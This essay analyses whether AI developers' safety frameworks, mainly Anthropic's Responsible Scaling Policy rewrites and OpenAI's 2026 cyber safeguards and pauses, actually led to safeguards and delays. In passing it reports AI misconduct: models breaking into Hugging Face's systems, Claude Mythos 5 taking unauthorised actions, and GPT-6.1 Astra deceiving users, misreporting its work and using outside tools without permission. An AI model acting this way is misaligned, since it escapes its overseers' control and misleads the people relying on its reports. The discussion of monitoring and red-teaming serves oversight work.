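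OpenAI therefore increased the protections for the Sol models when their rating rose. This must be partly because GPT-6.2 Sol was more dangerous, and a careful company might have protected it better without any framework. But general alarm after the Hugging Face incident can't easily explain why OpenAI held GPT-6 Sol to the older standard two months after the incident, then applied a stricter one when the next version crossed the threshold.

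The table applies the four tests to OpenAI's cases, with Anthropic's and Google's for comparison.

| Case | Did the requirement come first? | Did it stay as strict? | Did the safeguard meet it? | Did the requirement cause the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 classifiers | Yes, for the stronger system | Loosened in 2024, then unchanged until launch | Fairly strong case for the public product; contractors had no filters for eleven months | Probably |
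| Anthropic, ASL-3 security | Partly; some work began before the policy | Loosened in 2024 and again days before launch | Outsiders can't check | Partly |
| OpenAI, biological safeguards, 2025 | Partly; o3 had a monitor before the framework required one | Reworded three months before launch, with no numerical standard | OpenAI patched seven universal attacks; no published retest at launch | Partly |
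| OpenAI, High cyber safeguards, 2026 | Yes, for the general duty to protect High models | Hard to judge, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient | Little published outside evidence | Plausibly |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber safeguards, 2026 | Yes, though the Hugging Face incident prompted some of the controls | OpenAI chose the stricter rating on mixed evidence | Four outside companies found no serious jailbreak; the monitors have known gaps | Probably, together with the incident |
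| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, weapons | Google judged the model below the threshold | Not tested by this release | No heightened safeguard required | Not tested by this release |

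## What happened to the requirements that could not yet be met?

Anthropic never finished defining its requirements above ASL-3, and it never met them. In February 2026 it turned the most demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the implied promise to pause if it fell short. It kept its ASL-3 protections and explained the change openly. But the change makes the ASL-3 success weaker evidence that requirements lead developers to build new safeguards, because Anthropic may keep only the requirements it can meet.

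### What the old policy asked for above ASL-3

In 2023 Anthropic published a first guess at what ASL-4 would require. It should be "prohibitively costly" for a state to steal an ASL-4 model, even with help from a significant number of employees and the model itself. Anthropic mentioned secure rooms like those intelligence agencies use, and software protection suited to top secret material. It thought meeting these requirements would probably take new security research and "multiple years of advance planning".

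By version 2.2, Anthropic had tied ASL-4 to its two highest thresholds, CBRN-4 for weapons and AI R&D-5 for automated research. ASL-4 security would protect model weights from state-level attackers, and Anthropic thought AI R&D-5 might need even stronger security.

Version 2.2's detailed rules for pausing training covered only ASL-3. For higher levels, the requirement to pause came from Anthropic's general promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had been more explicit in 2023, when it also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

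### Is state-proof security possible?

The research institute RAND grades security from SL1 to SL5 in a report on protecting model weights that Anthropic had used as guidance. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged it "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic quoted this assessment in 2026 when it argued that its higher requirements might be impossible to meet without collective action.

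The quotation is weaker evidence than it seems, because RAND's conclusion about SL5 doesn't settle whether a company could reach SL4, one level lower. Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with SL4. RAND's report also came out in May 2024, and a year later, in version 2.2, Anthropic still described its required safeguards as achievable with enough investment and planning.

Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the two higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the model weights against state-backed attackers in that time unless the company paused, possibly for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was similar. The necessary measures seemed to him incompatible with being a "high-velocity AI development company".

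On this account, the obstacle is speed, so someone who thinks Anthropic should slow down could accept everything Karnofsky says about the difficulty and still conclude that the requirement was right.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

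| Dangerous ability | Required in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Recommended for the industry in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
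| Helping expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | ASL-4 deployment and security expected, for help to state programmes | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise governments on detection | Safeguards that hold against well-resourced attackers, with security around SL4 |
| Sabotage by a model with wide access | A written safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Report on the risk regularly | A strong argument that the model won't carry out catastrophic sabotage |
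| Automating AI research | At least ASL-4 security, with a written safety case expected | Security research, central records, alignment tests, better red-teaming, externally reviewed reports | Security around SL4, and controls that bind even the chief executive |

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

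In 2023, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. But under version 3.0 of its safety framework, it can justify going ahead partly by pointing to the risk that rivals already pose. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

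Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

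A delay hurts Anthropic least in these situations, because either no rival is close enough to overtake it or every rival carries the same burden. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which the old commitment seemed to cover. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor introduces, provided the cost is comparable or lower, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

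Williams and Freund describe this as a change in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did less. Now it starts from weaker ones, which it will raise if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

The wording of ASL-3 also changed. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against a list of attackers, while version 3.0 requires it to keep its existing protections or replace them with equally good ones. The rewrite removed the list that Habryka and Karnofsky had been arguing about, so their dispute over insiders matters much less now, though it was not resolved.

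### Risk reports and the roadmap

Anthropic replaced the higher requirements with commitments to publish risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The risk reports are due every three to six months and cover Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. They must state how dangerous the models are with safeguards in place and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The roadmap lists nonbinding goals with dates, and Anthropic must report on whether it meets them.

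Outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the public version leaves out something important. The reviewers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. This review is stricter than the annual check on procedure, but in February 2026 none of Anthropic's models was capable enough to trigger it.

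### From version 3.1 to 3.4

None of the later versions restored the old requirements. In version 3.4, Anthropic still lists SL4 only as a recommendation.

Anthropic did add some oversight. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. After readers found the language on pausing unclear, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The current text goes slightly further and says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This is only a statement of intent, and an outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken it.

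Anthropic has also rewritten both of the higher thresholds. In February, the threshold for new weapons covered a model that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has covered a model that could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach, and the second makes it easier.

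The threshold for automated research has changed more. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a field whose effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year. Two years of growth in one would be:

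9 × 9 = 81-fold

In July, Anthropic decided that the second test would not be met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed level, for example because other sources of progress were running out. It reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of a runaway acceleration. That aim is coherent, but AI could come to do a very large share of the research before Anthropic's strongest recommendations applied.

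### The case for goals within reach

Karnofsky regards the old design as a mistake that he helped to make. In 2023 he and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked what it would take to keep the risk low, rather than what a company could manage. He assumed that companies would object to impossible demands, that some demands might be easier to meet than they looked, and that people would "figure something out" about the rest. He did not expect the policies to become promises that were difficult to revise.

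Karnofsky saw two bad effects at Anthropic. Work towards ASL-4 was less urgent than work towards ASL-3 had been, because staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope the deadline was far away. The policy also gave the company a reason to underestimate its models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made an unreasonable judgment.

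An announcement from two weeks before the rewrite somewhat supports his account. Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgments than it liked. The timing also looks bad, since version 3.0 then removed that threshold, along with the requirement to write a safety case for any model that crossed it. But crossing AI R&D-4 would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had the ASL-3 security that the threshold required and had voluntarily published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6.

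Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when the target is "ambitious but achievable". He compared it to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. Jailbreak resistance had been both ambitious and achievable, but security against state attackers was so far out of reach that he thought the goal distorted both planning and risk assessment.

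The argument about motivation is persuasive. But a safety requirement also defines when a company should not go ahead, whether or not the company can meet it. An airline that can't repair an engine in time still shouldn't fly the plane. Karnofsky's answer is that a pause by one company achieves little if its customers switch to a rival with weaker safeguards, so his case depends heavily on how rivals would respond.

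### Would a pause have persuaded anyone?

Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously and could have prompted others to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptable while defending the release won't get the same reaction. They concluded that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a dangerously risky model.

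Karnofsky expected most people to see a pause as a false alarm. Even a well-resourced randomised trial had left Anthropic in a "zone of ambiguity" over biology, and he expected such uncertainty to last for a long time. He accepted that pausing to sound the alarm might someday be the best option.

Neither side can cite a real case. A pause would be more convincing than a report because the company gives something up, but people who doubted the danger could still blame the pause on technical trouble or bad judgment. The old policy would at least have forced Anthropic to pause, invoke its escape clause or publicly change the rules when the danger arrived. Karnofsky preferred to change the rules early, partly because he thought a last-minute change would send a much worse signal to other companies.

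### Who decides what counts as a strong argument?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had kept almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. The company promises to make a good argument, but as he put it, "They decide what is a good argument." He sympathised with a company that can't foresee every red line but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic could not name any.

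His objection is largely right about releases. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, as they did under the old policy, but for the higher levels they no longer have a required standard to measure it against. Mowshowitz saw some value in the risk reports, the roadmap, and the requirement for senior approval of big advances. He expected Anthropic mostly to do what it thought right, but saw little in the new plan that would stop it from doing otherwise.

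Williams and Freund had similar worries about a company assessing its own work. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its roadmap goals, or board approval for every model above a certain level of ability. Both would have been fairly easy to adopt. They also thought that if regulation was the only solution to the collective problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

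Even so, they came to view the rewrite more favourably as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and say so. If Anthropic had paused, it would have lost its place among the leading developers. Using the escape clause would have tempted it to exaggerate how little risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the promise and say so, since they had never expected a real pause. They also valued the new information about models that Anthropic uses internally, which no other leading company published in such a structured way.

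Anthropic could have chosen a position between those options, such as promising a pause of fixed length or a date for reaching SL4, while still admitting that it wouldn't stop indefinitely on its own. Williams and Freund's suggestions about staffing and board approval are similar middle options.

### The selection problem

The rewrite also affects how much anyone can learn from ASL-3. If a developer keeps the requirements it can meet and revises the others, it will have met every requirement still in force. Its record will look excellent, but outsiders will have learned little about what it would do if a requirement became very burdensome.

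The rough calculation below, which uses invented percentages, shows how little an observer can learn from this. Suppose a strict developer usually meets its requirements even when doing so harms its interests, while a flexible one meets them only when the harm is tolerable. The observer starts out thinking Anthropic is equally likely to be either.

| What the observer sees | Chance if firm | Chance if flexible | Observer's belief that Anthropic is firm |
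|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 50% |
| It meets an affordable requirement | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| It then drops an expensive one before it applies | 30% | 90% | 27% |

Meeting the requirement that was practical to meet barely changes the observer's estimate, because both kinds of developer would probably do it. The effect of the rewrite depends on the assumed 30% chance that a firm developer would rewrite a requirement. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's argument would say that even a firm developer should drop a requirement once it looks like a mistake. If the chance is 80% instead, the observer's estimate returns to 50%.

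The changes to ASL-3 fit the less flattering explanation. As the launch approached, Anthropic kept the deployment wording and built the classifiers, but in May 2025 it narrowed the security standard to exclude the insiders who would have been hardest to stop. Protection from states, the more expensive requirement, became a recommendation. This pattern doesn't prove bad faith, because expensive requirements may also be the ones that add the least safety for the money, which is roughly Karnofsky's view.

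In the selection argument, the burden of a requirement is fixed, but the overhead of the classifiers fell from almost a quarter to about 1% in a year. Nobody knew in 2023 that this would be possible. ASL-3 therefore shows that a requirement can remain in place despite real uncertainty about how burdensome it will be, and that the work it prompts can reduce the burden. The loss of the SL4 requirement is regrettable partly because it has presumably weakened the pressure to find easier ways of meeting it.

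Anthropic's best defense is that it removed no protection already in place and said publicly what it was changing. It published the differences between its own plans and what it thinks safety requires, and Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for making its promise look firmer than it was. Anthropic also had not declared any model to be over the higher thresholds, so it did not escape a pause that was already due.

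This is a good defence against the charge of deception, but not against the charge that developers lower requirements they can't meet, because Anthropic did roughly that above ASL-3. The delays of late 2026 are better evidence of what Anthropic will do when safety requires sacrifices.

### How the roadmap goals have fared

By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had completed most of the roadmap goals that had come due.

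| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| First results from the security projects | 15 May for one, later moved; 30 September for the other | "Broadly achieved" by 30 September |
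| Systematic checks on Claude's training and behaviour | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Red-teaming that outperforms the bounty programme | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open; widened in October |

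Some of these were easy to meet. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it could write the data report and choose its security projects, but neither task by itself made a model safer. After the report, it decided not to set a new public goal because it thought its internal processes would supply enough pressure. That may be right, but it seems at odds with the company's reason for publishing goals, which is that internal pressure tends to fall short.

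The red-teaming goal was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biology classifiers and compared the results with bounty submissions from April to September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic got this strong result almost three months early, but it is also worrying, because an attacker who built a similar system might not need human experts either.

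The goal that Anthropic retired concerned Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, which is separate from the rules used to train the classifiers. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against the document and to test its alignment arguments thoroughly. The data check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. It tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, although it had felt highly confident about that part of the goal. The interpretability work, which it had been less sure of, went ahead.

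Anthropic said it was retiring the goal so that it could consider which alignment goals work best. It had already relaxed one deadline in July, the 90 days it has to update the public Constitution. It began counting them from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, which comes later than the internal change. It recorded both changes and kept the old wording online, so readers can see what it gave up. The old policy's change log was much less informative about progress.

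None of the goals commits Anthropic to reach SL4 by any date. The closest is the project on isolated environments, which is still at the prototype stage. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that protecting weights from states would take years of planning. It started the isolated environments project in spring 2026, and it thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

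## Have developers held models back until safeguards were ready?

OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back several times in 2026 until safeguards were ready. Only one of those delays, OpenAI's in August, followed from a rule in the company's safety framework, though it began as a response to a security incident. In the other cases, the company's leaders chose to delay and decided when to end the delay.

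The US government held models back that year too. Those restrictions are no evidence about safety frameworks, because the developers did not choose them.

| When in 2026 | What was on hold | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| June | Anthropic's two most advanced models; wide release of GPT-5.6 | US government |
| July to August | Training runs and some internal use of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, partly under its framework |
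| Summer | Training of unreleased Claude models | Anthropic |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI |
| November | General release of new frontier Claude models; pretraining of the next one | Anthropic |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but decided against a general release because it thought the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require this decision.

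Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic described the model as having similar capabilities to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had strict safeguards on biology and cyberattacks, and Anthropic made a separate version without them, Claude Mythos 5. The restriction therefore lasted about two months and ended when Anthropic had filters it was willing to rely on.

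Those filters were strict but imprecise, especially in biology. Anthropic needed safeguards before it could release its models, and it sometimes waited for good ones and sometimes released crude ones that left users to put up with false positives.

Restricting access is also a safeguard, and it can fail, as it did when contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview.

### Restrictions from Washington

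Days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Later in June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Anthropic restored the withdrawn models on 1 July.

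Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 ready. The government could overrule that judgment, although no developer's own framework gives an outsider that power.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, so it can delay training as well as release. GPT-6 Astra was the first test of this.

OpenAI delayed some work on its models before its framework clearly required it to, since it had not yet concluded that any of them might be Critical. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, on the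 latest models it meant to deploy.

That changed on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and that it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Read literally, the rule covers a model that has reached Critical, but OpenAI applied it 25 days before deciding that Astra had done so.

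OpenAI used the time to build several things:

- stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model
- network controls meant to stop one compromised machine from giving access to the internet or to other internal systems
- monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol line

The developer had previously focused its monitoring on the runs it thought riskiest and had missed some that used tools. Under the new system, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

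On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which presumably gave everyone else a strong interest in seeing the security work finished. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, but kept holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations in early September, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that ordinary paying customers were due to get it within days.

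OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave few figures. The most useful one is for monitoring, which needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves. That is close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's first classifiers added, and OpenAI has the same reason to look for a design that needs less computing power.

This is the best example of a written requirement delaying a frontier model. Still, OpenAI's leaders decided when the safeguards were good enough, so less careful leaders could have complied with a much shorter pause.

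OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the decision to Astra nearing the threshold. Critics of these frameworks worry that developers will change a rule just as a model runs into it. OpenAI, however, said it wanted to extend the framework, and it had already accepted the delays that the existing text called for.

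### Anthropic's summer pause

On 14 August, Anthropic still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) connects the pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

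The pause had probably begun by the time Anthropic made its confident statement. If so, anyone who relied on what the company was saying in mid-August would have been wrong about what it was doing. Developers may delay work more often than outsiders know, but a delay revealed only afterwards is hard to check.

Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave its pretraining researchers security and safeguard work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

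Exit criteria work much like the old ASL-3 requirement, on a smaller scale. People who want to end the pause and return to building products must first finish the safety work. How much this achieves depends on how demanding the criteria are. The policy then in force allowed Anthropic to pause but did not require it to, so its leaders set these criteria in response to the incidents.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

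OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model could complete harder tasks without help than OpenAI's earlier models and wrote better, but it had become worse in two ways. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

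In this case, the missing safeguard was safe behaviour by the model itself. A classifier can block an answer about a pathogen, but a filter can't easily make an agent safe if it misreports its actions. OpenAI did not try to fix this model for release and said it would work on the safety of later, more capable models.

It is unclear whether a written rule compelled the decision. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had introduced what its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use of Astra and similar models, so it had a procedure that could stop a model. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said that the model had regressed in those two areas, wasn't reliable enough to release safely and "didn't quite meet the bar", but didn't say whether a written rule set that bar. On the same day, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety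 cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was still working on a framework to codify this. Leaders seem to have made the decision under an internal standard that they hadn't finished writing down.

OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product, which is a more convincing sacrifice than postponing one that doesn't exist yet. But commercial reasons could also explain the decision, because customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. The weapons classifiers are different, because customers mostly notice them when they block something harmless. OpenAI also had a political reason for caution, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, as Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security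 concerns*.

Customers had to wait only a month or two for a new model, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Even so, it released two generations of its most capable model between September and November.

### What Anthropic held back in November

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two separate delays, each meant to make time for different work.

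The first is Anthropic's pause in the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Existing models stay on sale. Anthropic could probably release a stronger model and still keep its promise to maintain the ASL-3 filters, so the pause goes further than its policy requires.

The second is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wants the time mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of both for its next generation of models and did not yet meet it. No incident prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week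 delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

Anthropic set a requirement, found that it fell short and waited, which is how the original policy was supposed to work. But it set the requirement only shortly before the delay and hasn't said what the requirement is, so when training starts in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic has met it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls these steps "voluntary and unilateral".

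Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If 100 of them stay for only the six weeks of the delay, they will do more than eleven person-years of work.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its computing power on the later stages anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule this out. The staff moves are some evidence against it, because pretraining researchers might have been free between runs, but the people who work on reinforcement learning would have been especially busy. Another reader thought faking a pause would be an enormous risk after such a public announcement,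 since an employee would probably expose it.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had completed its stock market flotation eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion, so the announcement could no longer reduce the proceeds. OpenAI's troubles had slowed it that autumn, which made waiting less risky for Anthropic. These circumstances make the delay weaker evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice under pressure. They also suggest that a pause may do a developer less harm than Anthropic feared in February, when it gave up its commitment to pause partly because rivals might overtake it.

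Amodei wants the law to require such delays. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that his proposals include blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic used to impose a similar rule on itself, but this one would also apply to its competitors.

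### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect of the pretraining delay. Its median estimate is that a six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who published the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

The effect is so small because research doesn't stop. Anthropic's staff can go on improving their methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January will benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better methods make each day of training 1.2 times as productive by January. A run that would have needed 100 days then needs:

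100 ÷ 1.2 = about 83 days

The company gets back 17 of the 42 days it lost. It may recover more by using its idle computing power for experiments.

Anthropic's other new commitment is shorter but has a larger effect in these models. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making AI more capable. The wait recurs with each generation, interrupting the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The estimates below assume that the waits continue throughout that process.

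| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all office work | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician and AI risk writer Olle Häggström found Anthropic's offer almost too inadequate for words and compared it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while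 driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

This is hard to answer as a criticism of Anthropic's attempt to slow AI down. But a safeguard requirement has a different purpose, which is to make sure certain work is done before a certain step. An inspector who keeps a restaurant closed for three days until its fire exits work has enforced the rule, even if people in the city eat out as often as before. Similarly, the six weeks are evidence that the requirement worked if Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November with weaker security.

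A requirement that works well may cause no delay. Anthropic's staff worked on the ASL-3 classifiers for well over a year before Claude Opus 4 needed them, partly to avoid holding up the launch. A long pause can mean that a company takes its requirement seriously or that it prepared badly.

A company that sets itself an easy standard would also have a short delay, so the length of a delay is weak evidence by itself. What ended it is more informative. OpenAI restarted its large training run once the new security requirements were in place, and Anthropic's engineers had to meet their exit criteria before they could return to product work. Anthropic has named January as the end of its pretraining delay but kept the option of waiting longer. If it does wait longer while OpenAI is not slowing down, that would be much stronger evidence than the original six weeks.
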